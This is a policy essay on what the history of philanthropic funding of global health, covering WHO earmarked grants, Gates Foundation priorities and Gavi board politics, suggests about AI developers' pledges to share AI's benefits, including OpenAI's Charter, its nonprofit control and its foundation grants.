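# What large private foundations' record in global health teaches about AI developers' pledges to share the benefits

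## Private foundations, the WHO and the promises of AI developers

Global health is the effort to prevent and treat disease across borders, above all in countries that cannot pay for it alone. Governments supply most of the money. Private foundations have supplied much of the rest for over a century, which has given them a say in which diseases get attention and how they are tackled. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now make comparable promises, saying that their technology will bring large gains in health, income and knowledge and that they will make sure those gains spread widely. A benefit pledge is a public promise of this kind from an AI developer, its nonprofit or its founders. The oldest benefit pledges are about ten years old, too recent to judge by their results. The foundations have a much longer record, which historians, evaluators and critics have studied in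 detail.

### The WHO and the foundations

The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, is the United Nations' specialized agency for health and has staff in more than 150 places. Governments run it. According to WHO's *Governance*, its supreme body is the World Health Assembly, to which all 194 member states send delegations once a year. The delegates meet in Geneva and work through an agenda from the Executive Board, a group of 34 technically qualified members (World Economic Forum, 2026). The Board nominates the Director-General, who heads the organization, and the Assembly makes the appointment. Each state has one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. Foundations have no vote, however much they give, although WHO accepts their money in addition to the fees that member states owe.

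A private foundation is a charity funded mainly from one source, usually the fortune of a single donor or family. It invests that fortune and gives some of it away each year. Trustees decide where the money goes, and the founder or the sitting trustees usually choose new trustees. Emer Breen and Ramya Kumar, two public health researchers who are critical of the foundations, see a gap in accountability here. In *Private foundations and their global health grant-making patterns* (2023), they point out that the public helps to pay, because tax relief on charitable gifts costs the US government about $50 billion. They also write that foundations need not report to governments or the public. That is overstated for the United States, where a private foundation must file a yearly tax return that anyone can read and must pay out roughly 5 percent of its assets a year. But nobody outside the board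 can vote a trustee out. Defenders of foundations see this freedom as their great strength, since trustees can back a slow or unpopular idea that a minister facing an election would drop.

Three foundations matter most here. John D. Rockefeller, the oil magnate, set up the Rockefeller Foundation in 1913. It was the most influential foundation in health between the two world wars, and it helped to shape the WHO at its start. Its net assets were $6.9 billion in 2021, modest by current standards. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity set up in 1936 under the will of the drug manufacturer Henry Wellcome, is one of the largest philanthropic funders of clinical research. Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates created the Gates Foundation in 2000. Its three main goals, according to its *Foundation fact sheet*, are to end preventable deaths of mothers and children, to control or eradicate deadly diseases,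 and to help people out of poverty.

Breen and Kumar added up the health grants that each foundation listed on its website for 2018 to 2020 and found totals of $199 million for Rockefeller, $3.2 billion for Wellcome and $7.8 billion for Gates. The Gates figure is, if anything, low, because it excludes the fund through which the foundation invests in companies. WHO was one of the two biggest recipients of Gates money. Private foundations' share of international health aid to poorer countries rose from 7.0 percent in 1990 to 14.6 percent in 2020.

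### Charters, nonprofit control and company-designed programs

Pledges to share AI's benefits come in three forms, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used all three. The simplest is a charter, a published statement of principles. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reprinted, it said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment "to ensure it is used for the benefit of all" and says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

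The Charter also has an unusual clause that commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The rough trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

OpenAI's Charter is still on its website, including the rival clause, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the company to keep the Charter in use as a condition of its 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates who opposed the restructuring, welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but noted that the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

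In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a new list of five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compared the two texts and found that the new one does not contain the rival clause. By June, OpenAI (2026) was presenting the five as the principles that guide its work. The company therefore has two public sets of principles, and as Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September, it has given little indication of how it now regards the older commitment.

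The content of the promise has changed too. In 2016 OpenAI wrote about how the benefits would be distributed, and used the word "evenly". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets the goal of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", and *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) aims to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". These are promises of access to a product. Access may well be the best route to a shared gain, but it is not the gain itself, just as handing out bed nets is not the same as reducing malaria. Altman concedes that access may not be enough, writing that governments may need "new economic models" so that everyone can share in the wealth AI creates.

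Nonprofit control is a promise that a charity or trust will have the right to appoint or remove a company's directors. This is supposed to keep the company to its public purpose when that purpose conflicts with profit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the directors. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit "will retain control and oversight" over the new company.

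Unlike a charter, that agreement has a signatory outside OpenAI who can take a dispute over it to a court in San Francisco. In Delaware, where the nonprofit has its legal home, the state attorney general also represents the people a charity is meant to serve. In OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), but the attorney general answers to the voters of a state with about a million inhabitants.

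Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built a variant with no charity above the company. The few trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed the trust's share of board seats to grow to a majority. How much either arrangement can secure depends on details such as how many people sit on both of OpenAI's boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the first year, counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both.

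A company-designed program is the form that looks most like ordinary philanthropy. The developer or its nonprofit picks a purpose, then supplies money, staff time or usage credits (free or discounted use of its AI models). The OpenAI Foundation has three priority areas. One has the stated aim of "Helping communities worldwide benefit from AI now and at scale", and the others are disease research and "AI resilience", its name for technical work on AI's benefits and risks. Google pays for Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India so that AI tools can handle the dialects people use there. Unlike a charter, programs like these produce things an outsider can count. The giver also chooses the purpose and can end the program at any time.

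### Gates and the AI developers as partners

Foundations and AI developers already work together. At Davos in early 2026, Bill Gates announced a $50 million partnership between his foundation and OpenAI to improve health care in Rwanda, and a $200 million partnership with Anthropic followed a few months later (Rinaldi, 2026, *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA*). In September the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. The timing had a lot to do with governments' heavy cuts to global health aid. The foundation had also reported the first rise in child deaths this century. Mark Suzman, its chief executive, said in an interview that efficiencies from AI could not make up for the billions governments had withdrawn (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

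A week later, the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) announced a larger coalition of 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to let people use AI in their own language and voice.

The coalition is a convenient test case for the four questions that make the foundations' history useful for judging AI developers' pledges. Who contributed what, and on what terms? What did the coalition produce? Who could object, and did their objections make any difference? Would the same conditions hold for AI?

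The signatories have made commitments about what they will contribute, and a secretariat will track them. Some of the work, such as Project Vaani, predates the coalition, and the organizers describe their job as coordinating existing efforts. The coalition's results should therefore be compared with what would have happened without it. If Google would have recorded the speech for Project Vaani anyway, the coalition cannot count the recordings among its results.

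The goal is to reach more than 3 billion people in five years, but it is harder to say whether reaching them will improve their health. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) repeats the foundation's own example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her water has broken, which a model could translate as "thrown away water". A better translation could save her life, provided there is a clinic with a midwife within reach.

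The least settled part is who can object. One usable definition of accountability is that others can set standards for an actor, learn whether it meets them, and penalize it if it does not. Suzman told Pollard that details such as the coalition's governance were still being worked out, and that the foundation might nudge partners where larger gaps remained, which is a weak sanction. The speakers of the languages may have a stronger one, since they can withhold their data. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, where communities upload recordings and texts on their own terms, calls training on language scraped from the web the "original sin" of many AI tools.

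### Where a developer is unlike a foundation

How far lessons from vaccines and clinics apply to AI depends on how closely an AI developer resembles a foundation, and the two differ in some basic respects. Most plainly, the developer sells the product whose gains it promises to share. A foundation that pays for measles vaccine earns nothing when a child gets the injection. When someone in Kigali starts using OpenAI's products, the company may well help that person, but it also gains a customer. Altman writes that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power "while our revenue is relatively small" because it believes in universal prosperity. That may be its motive, but the spending is poor evidence of it, because a company that only wanted to dominate the market would buy the same computers.

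The company has a serious argument that commerce can spread a technology further than charity could. Altman and Pachocki use the example of electricity, picturing power lines reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The history of rural electrification supports their argument only in part. Private utilities reached many customers but found most farms unprofitable. Only about one in ten farms had power in the mid-1930s, when the federal government began lending money to rural cooperatives to build the lines.

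The contrast between foundations and companies is also less sharp than it seems. Three of the twenty biggest recipients of Gates Foundation health grants from 2018 to 2020 were for-profit companies. Bill Gates also co-founded Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of OpenAI after its restructuring.

The Gates Foundation also differs from AI developers in that no rival can put it out of business, so it loses little if it takes an extra year to consult a health ministry. An AI developer that slows down, or diverts computing power from its next model to a free service, may fall behind. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and it made the promise to stop and assist in response. Altman and Pachocki now hope that an international organization could coordinate the leading developers, because the incentives of commercial and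 national competition "are hard to escape". A promise that a company can keep only if its competitors keep it too is weaker than one that depends only on a single donor.

The Rockefeller Foundation can make grants even if oil sells badly this year, but the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI. A New York Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), valued the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 above those of any private foundation in the country, and nearly all of them were OpenAI shares or rights to shares. If the company does badly, there will be less money for sharing its benefits. If the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, the Foundation receives additional shares. Not For Private Gain is particularly worried about this bonus because the Foundation can halt the release of an unsafe model and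 now has a financial reason to prefer faster releases.

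## How earmarked grants steer the WHO

Foundations have no vote in the World Health Assembly, but the Assembly's votes only partly determine how WHO spends its money. Every two years the member states approve a program budget, which sets out what WHO should do and what each item should cost. Their membership fees cover only a small part of that budget. WHO has to raise the rest from donors, most of whom pay only for the items they choose.

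WHO's member countries pay membership fees, called assessed contributions, which depend mainly on a country's wealth and population. WHO can spend these fees on anything in its budget. Any money beyond them, from a government or a private donor, is a voluntary contribution. Most voluntary contributions are earmarked, meaning the donor names a purpose and WHO must spend the money on it. The Gates Foundation's *World Health Organization Pakistan Country Office* (2025) is a typical earmarked grant. It provides $23,990,000 over 16 months for polio campaigns and other vaccination work in Pakistan. If the Pakistan office decided during the grant that it needed midwives more than vaccinators, it could not simply use this money to hire them.

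### From the approved budget to the money

WHO's offices estimate what their plans will cost about 15 months before the work begins. According to WHO's online manual, the estimates go through a regional and then a global review before the Executive Board and the Assembly consider the total. For 2024–2025 the Assembly approved $6.83 billion. The base segment, which covers WHO's core mandate, was the largest at $4.97 billion. Polio eradication, emergencies and a few special programs have separate segments.

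Approval permits WHO to do the work but provides no cash. In 2024–2025 assessed contributions covered 17 percent of the base segment, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. WHO can also move around money from two smaller sources, the overhead it charges on donors' grants and a pool of unconditional gifts. WHO expected these two sources and the assessed contributions to make up 42 percent of the base segment's funding, according to its *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). Donors had attached a purpose to the rest.

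By 31 March 2025, 15 months into the two-year period, three lines of the budget stood as follows.

| Budget line, 2024–2025 | Approved by member states | Raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio eradication | $694.3 million | $1,113.7 million | 160% |
| Better access to essential health services | $1,534.7 million | $1,642.6 million | 107% |
| Fewer people suffering financial hardship | $112.7 million | $49.1 million | 44% |

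The third line pays for work with governments on financing health care so that the bills do not ruin patients. Health costs cause financial hardship for 2.1 billion people, according to UN News (2026). In WHO's African region, just 17 percent of this line's budget had been raised.

The polio figure, the most striking of the three, is a poor guide. WHO warns against reading it as a surplus, because outbreaks drive spending in that segment. The approved budget also poorly predicted where the money would go. It set aside $20 million for polio work in the African region, and donors supplied $468 million.

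The other two lines make a fairer comparison because both are in the base segment and serve the goal of universal health coverage. That goal as a whole had raised 102 percent of its budget, so WHO called it fully funded. Within it, the services line was $108 million over its budget and the hardship line was $64 million under. The excess would have more than covered the shortfall, but WHO cannot move earmarked money from one line to another. Too few donors chose to fund the work on financial hardship, and by that date WHO had spent only a third of the approved sum, although no delegate had voted to halve the work.

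Earmarking can also leave an organization short of money for salaries even when its budget is almost fully funded. WHO had raised, or expected to raise, 96 percent of its base budget, but forecast a $317 million shortfall in salaries for existing staff. It blamed the mismatch mainly on how much of its money donors had tied to specific purposes. WHO closed the gap by the end of 2025, partly by restricting travel and purchasing and not replacing retiring staff.

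In WHO's *Executive Overview* of its results for 2024–2025, however, the hardship line met two of its four targets and the services line met seven of its 15, which is about the same rate. Four targets are too few to prove much, and staff may have set them with a small budget in mind, but these figures don't support the claim that earmarking damages results.

WHO divided its flexible money roughly as the member states had planned and did not use it to offset the donors' choices. Of the flexible money that went to technical work, the services line received 38 percent and the hardship line 2 percent, close to their shares of the approved budget for that work, which were about 39 and 3 percent. The earmarked money, which came on top, then determined which lines ended up better funded.

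### What the Gates Foundation chose

For *Who's leading WHO?*, published in *BMJ Global Health* in October 2025, Jonathan Kennedy of Queen Mary University of London and Riddhi Thakrar of University College London searched the Gates Foundation's website, which yielded records of more than 36,000 grants. They picked out those made to WHO between 2000 and 2024 and coded each by the disease, health issue and activity it paid for. They found 640 grants worth $5.5 billion, according to *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, published by BMJ Group, the journal's publisher.

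Almost 60 percent of the money, $3.2 billion, went to polio. Health system strengthening, which covers general capacity such as staff, clinics, records and supplies, got $37.4 million, or 0.7 percent. Water and sanitation got 0.2 percent. Non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, got less than 1 percent, although they cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide.

Polio also received far more grant money than the other infectious diseases. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota, reports in *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* that grants for malaria and other mosquito-borne diseases totaled $296.9 million, and those for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections $240.2 million. Kennedy and Thakrar argue that malaria and HIV affect global health much more than polio does.

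When grants are coded by purpose, the figure for non-communicable diseases depends on where the coder draws the line. The foundation gave WHO $58.5 million for work on cervical cancer, mostly on the virus that causes it and vaccines against that virus, and $51.8 million for work on smoking. Counting both as spending on non-communicable disease brings the share to only about 2 percent. A grant's topic label can also mislead. The Gates Foundation's *World Health Organization* (2025), a grant made just after the study period, carries the topic "Polio", but it pays for health centers and mobile teams that provide primary care, with polio vaccination as one service among several. Coding the grant by its topic would miss the other services.

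It is harder to know what WHO would have done with the same $5.5 billion had it come without conditions, and the grant records don't show it. If WHO had spread the money in the proportions of its 2024–2025 budget, polio would have received about a tenth of it. But planners write budgets knowing which donors will pay for what, which may have led them to budget less for polio or for other programs than they otherwise would have. The Assembly resolved to eradicate polio in 1988, 12 years before the Gates Foundation existed, so WHO might well have spent a large share of any unrestricted money on eradication.

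The Gates Foundation supplied 56.5 percent of WHO's polio money in 2022 and 2023. It also covered around 35 percent of the 2020 budget of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, which WHO runs with other agencies, according to *Leveraging global investments for polio eradication to strengthen health systems' resilience*. Without the foundation, WHO would at least have had to find other backers for its polio work. A donor can have this kind of influence even when it shares the recipient's goal, because the donor can decide how long the recipient keeps working toward it.

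Kennedy and Thakrar also concede that a foundation's lack of interest in a neglected area does no harm where other donors pay for it, and they name health system strengthening as an area that others do fund. Their most quoted number, the 0.7 percent, therefore does not show that WHO's work on health systems was short of money. The harm comes where no large donor is interested, which creates what they call a "pocket of poverty" in the budget. WHO uses the same phrase for its underfunded lines, and its work on financial hardship is a good candidate for one.

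When CIDRAP asked about the study, WHO defended the partnership, saying that it had saved millions of lives and that capacity built for one disease can help with others. A polio surveillance team, for instance, can also report measles. The Gates Foundation's spokesperson said that governments bear the main responsibility for funding WHO and that the foundation hoped its own share would shrink. The foundation's grant terms fit less well with such a modest role. In an earlier version of the study, covering 1998 to 2022, Kennedy and Thakrar found that every Gates grant to WHO was earmarked. The foundation could have given a tenth of the same total without conditions.

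### Who held the assessed contributions down

Kennedy and Thakrar blame "the member states' failure to increase assessed contributions" over four decades, which forced WHO to look for money elsewhere. They resist reading these numbers as evidence that a billionaire's foundation has captured a public agency.

Assessed contributions, the fees that member governments pay, provided 75 percent of WHO's revenue in the early 1970s. Voluntary contributions became the main source during the 1990s, before the Gates Foundation made its first grant. One study puts them at about nine-tenths of revenue now, though they were 83 percent in 2025 alone. Governments had frozen the fees in nominal terms, so inflation reduced their value every year. *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization* (2018), a review of proposals for reform, found that member states, particularly rich donor countries,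 had still not agreed to end the freeze.

Why they kept it is disputed. Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of donor influence, suggests that it can be read as a deliberate strategy to keep WHO small and dependent on conditional money. The review points to a more ordinary obstacle, that WHO would first have to prove itself effective, efficient and trustworthy. Both could be true of the same finance ministry. A government that doubts WHO's competence has a reason to keep control of the money, and if it likes that control, it also has a reason to go on doubting.

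Governments also earmark far more than the Gates Foundation does. The foundation provided 9.5 percent of WHO's revenue from 2010 to 2023. If voluntary money makes up 90 percent of revenue and donors earmark 90 percent of that, the foundation accounts for roughly an eighth of all earmarked money. Even if it had dropped every condition, most of WHO's revenue would still have been earmarked. In its *WHA79* statement to the Assembly in May 2026, the European Union acknowledged that the balance between flexible and earmarked money "is also a responsibility of Member States".

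One of the critics' points still stands. Foundation money may have made the freeze easier to accept, because governments could keep fees frozen without seeing popular programs close. The grant records also can't show whether governments would have paid more without that money. But the charge is then that the foundation gave governments an excuse, which is much milder than a charge of capture.

### The budget after the US withdrawal

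In 2022, member states set out to raise assessed contributions in steps until they cover half of the base budget in 2030–2031, up from 16 percent in 2020–2021. They approved a 20 percent increase for 2024–2025, and WHO (2025) announced a second 20 percent increase, for 2026–2027, in May 2025. The aim was to make WHO less dependent on the whims of major donors, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*.

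By then the United States, the largest of those donors, had announced its withdrawal, which President Trump ordered on 20 January 2025 with effect a year later. WHO concluded that it would probably not receive the US fees outstanding for 2024–2025 and cut the assessed contributions it expected for the two years from $1,148 million to $887 million. It also lost $259 million in unspent US voluntary grants, some of it for polio. The first fee increase had therefore achieved very little by the end of the two years. The Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington and London, noted in a critical post, *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, that assessed contributions covered only 17 percent of the base budget, almost exactly the share at which the plan had started.

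The member states cut the 2026–2027 base budget to $4.2 billion, about 15 percent less than the Assembly had approved for the previous two years. Devex's *What you need to know about WHO's 2026-2027 budget proposal* calculated a 14 percent cut for a slightly larger draft. Most reports give the cut as 21 percent because they measure it against an earlier plan for $5.3 billion. The smaller total makes the fee plan look more successful. A second 20 percent increase takes assessed contributions to about $1.4 billion, which is a third of $4.2 billion but only about a quarter of $5.3 billion. If the US share goes unpaid again, the contributions received will cover only about a quarter of the smaller budget too.

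Felix Sassmannshausen, a journalist who covered the May 2026 Assembly, reported in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (2026) that the cuts had left WHO with 9.4 percent fewer staff by December 2025, and that it expected the loss to reach nearly a quarter by mid-2026. Headquarters went from 67 departments to 36. WHO gave up its scientific leadership of some tuberculosis trials and of multi-country newborn health trials. WHO's contingency fund for emergencies held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million, as an Ebola outbreak spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

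WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told the Executive Board in February 2026 that without the fee increase "we would have been in a far worse situation". He is probably right, because WHO can move assessed contributions to cover a shortfall more easily than its other money. By February it had raised about 85 percent of its core budget for 2026–2027, but in May the base budget was still $420 million short.

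Donors, meanwhile, kept tightening their terms. Money tied to a specific purpose made up 87 percent of voluntary contributions in 2022–2023, according to WHO, and 91 percent by the Center for Global Development's count in May 2026. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) described a German draft budget for 2027 that cut global health spending but slightly raised the country's assessed contribution.

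WHO also has trouble collecting its fees. It received only about 70 percent of what members owed for 2025, leaving $184 million unpaid. The United States owed three-quarters of that, but 46 other countries also failed to pay within the year. The only real penalty is loss of the vote. *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, from EMPHNET, a public health network based in the Middle East, reported that the United States stayed away in May 2026 and lost its voting rights for the 2027 Assembly. That penalty is unlikely to matter to the United States, which considers itself to have left WHO.

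The Assembly is due to vote in May 2027 on the third increase in assessed contributions. Tedros's successor will also be chosen by then. One candidate, the Indonesian health minister Budi Gunadi Sadikin, told AFP that he wants countries to pay more and WHO to put bigger sums into fewer projects (*Countries must pay more towards WHO*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). The Assembly has also asked WHO to host talks on reforming the wider system of global health bodies. The draft resolution excluded proposals for mergers or changes of mandate, as well as approaches to particular diseases, so the talks can hardly affect the programs that attract the most earmarked money.

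More flexible money would not end the arguments over priorities. The Center for Global Development wants a lean WHO that concentrates on global leadership, health security and public goods, and it complained that the cuts fell hardest on headquarters. Botswana's delegate, speaking for 47 African states, asked the WHO to preserve its support for regional and country offices. The WHO would still have to choose between these opposing demands, but each of the 47 governments would have a vote on the result, which they do not have when a donor chooses.

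### Grant terms in AI philanthropy

AI developers and their nonprofits also have to decide what terms to attach to their money. The OpenAI Foundation has made one set of unrestricted grants, a kind that WHO almost never gets. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million from its People-First AI Fund, a little over $300,000 each on average. The foundation launched a first round of the same size in 2025. The fund is also "product-agnostic", so recipients may use any company's AI tools or none.

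The recipients include a legal aid office in Bakersfield, California, which is testing AI tools for taking on new clients, and a jazz workshop in Nashville that plans to make its concert archive searchable. If the legal aid office finds that the tools make mistakes with its clients' housing cases, it can drop them and hire a paralegal. The WHO office in Pakistan cannot redirect its polio grant in this way. Recipients can also spend OpenAI Foundation money on a rival's model, which removes much of the commercial interest that makes other gifts from AI developers hard to judge. Usage credits, by contrast, buy only the giver's own product.

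But a funder can still steer with unrestricted grants by choosing who gets them. The foundation picked community services, arts and culture, and local journalism as the fields, and invited groups that wanted to explore AI. A homeless shelter that needs beds and has no interest in AI has little reason to apply. WHO receives assessed contributions whether or not the paying countries like its plans, but no recipient of the People-First fund has a similar claim to funding. The recipients are also all in the United States, although the charity's stated beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

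The foundation's other priorities, disease research and what it calls AI resilience, start from a purpose the foundation has chosen, as does OpenAI's $50 million health partnership with the Gates Foundation in Rwanda. These are closer to the Gates grants to WHO, and there are decent reasons to give this way. A funder that wants a treatment for a particular disease has to name the disease, and an outsider can later check whether the treatment exists. It will be much harder to say what 163 nonprofits with different aims achieved with $50 million. But earmarking also leaves the recipient less free to respond to what it finds.

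Targeted funding does the most harm when nobody can see what it leaves out. WHO's gaps are visible because member states approve a figure for each budget line and WHO publishes what it raised, which is how we know that its work on financial hardship was 44 percent funded. No comparable body has listed what AI's gains ought to pay for, so a need goes unrecorded if no developer is interested in it. Fixing this in a single country would cost fairly little. Rwanda's health ministry could publish its own priorities with a cost beside each, and OpenAI and the Gates Foundation could report which ones their $50 million covers.

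Unrestricted grants can also stop. The People-First fund has had two rounds, and the foundation's board will decide whether there is a third. Recipients that hire staff with these grants take a risk that is familiar to WHO from its US funding. An assessed contribution at least creates a debt, but WHO's 70 percent collection rate suggests that the debt is hard to enforce when the only penalty for not paying is losing a vote.

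## New health alliances in which funders hold board seats

A donor with no vote at the WHO can fund a body that gives it one. The Gates Foundation has a vote on the boards of Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Both were founded around 2000, outside the WHO. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had faced the same problem decades earlier, mostly funded public agencies and invited their leaders to meetings.

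### From the League of Nations to Bellagio

Rockefeller's International Health Division ran campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever and malaria in dozens of countries until 1951. It usually worked through governments and expected them to take over the cost. In some years the foundation also supplied between a third and a half of the budget of the League of Nations Health Organisation, a forerunner of the WHO. The money went to reports on epidemics and study tours for health officers. An American charity was therefore helping to run an agency of the League, which the United States never joined.

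Baru and Mohan (2018), in *Globalisation and neoliberalism as structural drivers of health inequities*, criticize both Rockefeller and Gates for favoring narrow technical fixes. But they credit Rockefeller, unlike Gates, with supporting government responsibility for public health and wanting a single international agency, which became the WHO.

In September 1978, delegates from 134 countries met at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and declared that everyone should have primary health care by 2000. The declaration covered food, clean water and sanitation as well as clinics, and treated health as part of economic and social development. It gave no costs or order of priority.

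The following April, Rockefeller invited the heads of several large funders, including the World Bank and the US aid agency, to its conference center in Bellagio, Italy. They discussed a paper by Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren, the head of the foundation's health sciences program. Walsh and Warren proposed "selective" primary care, a short list of measures such as vaccines and oral rehydration, chosen for the deaths each would prevent per dollar. They offered it as a strategy to use until countries could afford the full program. UNICEF built its child survival campaign of the 1980s around a similar list.

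There was a good argument for selective care, because a poor country in 1979 could not build the whole Alma-Ata program and children with measles needed care sooner. Still, 134 governments had agreed to that program, and a few dozen invited guests at Bellagio then gave funders a cheaper one. The guests did not need a vote because they already controlled the money.

### Who votes at Gavi and the Global Fund

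Gavi began with a $750 million grant from the Gates Foundation (Lee and Harmer 2010, *Ten years of the Global Alliance for Vaccines and Immunisation*). Its founders also included WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank, and all four have permanent board seats. The Global Fund followed in 2002, after Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called for a fund to fight AIDS. Governments provided most of its money from the start.

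| Voting seats | Gavi | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 | 8 |
| Recipient governments | 5 | 7 |
| Civil society | 1 | 3 |
| Foundations | 1 | 1 |
| Companies | 2 | 1 |
| WHO, UNICEF and World Bank | 3 | 0 |
| Research institutes | 1 | 0 |
| Independent individuals | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 20 |

Gavi's chief executive also sits on its board, without a vote. Formally, the existing members appoint new ones, much as a foundation's trustees do, although Gavi's rules reserve two-thirds of the votes for its partner institutions and constituencies. The board tries to reach consensus and can vote if it fails. Recipient governments and civil society together have six of the 27 votes, too few to block a proposal by themselves, whether it needs a simple or a two-thirds majority.

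Recipients have much more power at the Global Fund. Its board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten, one of donor governments, foundations and companies and the other of recipient governments and civil society. A contested decision needs two-thirds of each group, so when everyone is present, any four members of either group can block a proposal. The Gates Foundation, which has usually held the foundations' seat, needs three allies in its group to do so.

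The Gates Foundation does not have to keep earning its seat on Gavi's board, but donor governments share five seats according to how much each has pledged for the period. The United States lost its place because it had not pledged, Ravelo (2026) reported in *Scoop* in January. In July the US government released $600 million that it had withheld over what KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort* called "unsubstantiated safety concerns". The State Department said that it expected to return to the board, according to a Norwegian report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *USA frigir midler til vaksinealliansen Gavi umiddelbart*. It also repeated that it would not accept Gavi passing the money on to the WHO. A donor can therefore ask for both a board seat and restrictions on how its money is used.

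The United States' wish to regain its seat on Gavi's board may have had little to do with the payment, since Congress had already approved the money and senators were pressing for its release. Even so, it wants to return to the board and has shown no such interest in regaining its lost vote at the World Health Assembly. Its vote would count for far more on Gavi's board of 27 than in the Assembly.

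### A vote that the Gates Foundation lost

The best account of how a large funder's preference affects one of these boards is *The GAVI Alliance and the 'Gates approach' to health system strengthening*, by Katerini Storeng, an anthropologist at the University of Oslo. She studied a dispute over whether Gavi should pay for health systems as well as vaccines. Between 2010 and 2013, she interviewed 22 senior people from Gavi, UN agencies, donors, charities and universities, and sat in on their meetings.

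Julian Lob-Levitt, Gavi's chief executive from 2004, argued that the alliance should fund health systems, because vaccination depends on staff, transport and working clinics. Evaluations that Gavi had commissioned supported him, as did Britain and Norway, both major donors. The Gates Foundation, the US aid agency and senior vaccine experts opposed him. They doubted that anyone could define or measure such spending, and they feared it would change what Gavi was for. One supporter of the plan told Storeng that Bill Gates had privately called health systems spending "a complete waste of money". According to several people who were on the board, the drug companies' representatives backed the plan, presumably because stronger clinics would mean a steadier market for vaccines.

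In 2005 Gavi's board narrowly approved a plan to fund health systems, outvoting the foundation that had given Gavi its first $750 million. From 2007 to 2010 Gavi approved $568 million for health systems in 53 countries and paid out $315 million of it.

The foundation's side later won back much of what it had lost. Lob-Levitt's team had imagined flexible money with few conditions, but Gavi judged the grants by vaccination coverage and later made part of the money depend on meeting vaccination targets. A former board member had proposed using indicators that countries already collected, but the US aid agency and the Gates Foundation insisted on "clearer and more attributable" ones. Countries spent the grants mostly on vehicles and refrigerators. By late 2012 most of the plan's original supporters had left, and one official could name only two health systems specialists among about 120 staff.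 A former employee recalled taking down the health systems posters when Gates came to visit.

If the story is accurate, the staff took down the posters without being ordered to, because they were guessing what a funder would dislike. In that case, no change in the voting rules would have stopped them. Recipient governments also had board seats, but Storeng's interviewees thought these governments were poorly placed to use them. One European member found the board "highly intimidating".

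Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had lost the fight they were describing, and Storeng reports the claim that Lob-Levitt was pushed out only as a rumor. Many of the vaccine experts she spoke to shared Gates's doubts without any prompting from him. One told her that "health systems" was too vague for a funder to know what it was buying. Later experience partly supported the sceptics. *Advantages and disadvantages of channeling Gavi's health system strengthening funds*, a case study of how Gavi's health systems grants reached countries, found that Gavi often suspended them for one to three years, generally because recipients had mismanaged the money. However, the suspensions interrupted the work the grants funded.

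Gavi kept and expanded the program. According to the Center for Global Development, its board approved $1.3 billion for health systems for 2016–2020. That is about $260 million a year, up from $142 million a year in 2007–2010. *The Health Systems Funding Platform* recounts that the Global Fund's board was similarly divided and followed Gavi's example with only one dedicated round. In July 2025 Gavi's board approved a simpler policy for these grants and promised "a deliberate approach to primary healthcare". This is closer to what Lob-Levitt wanted, but it came almost 20 years after the vote.

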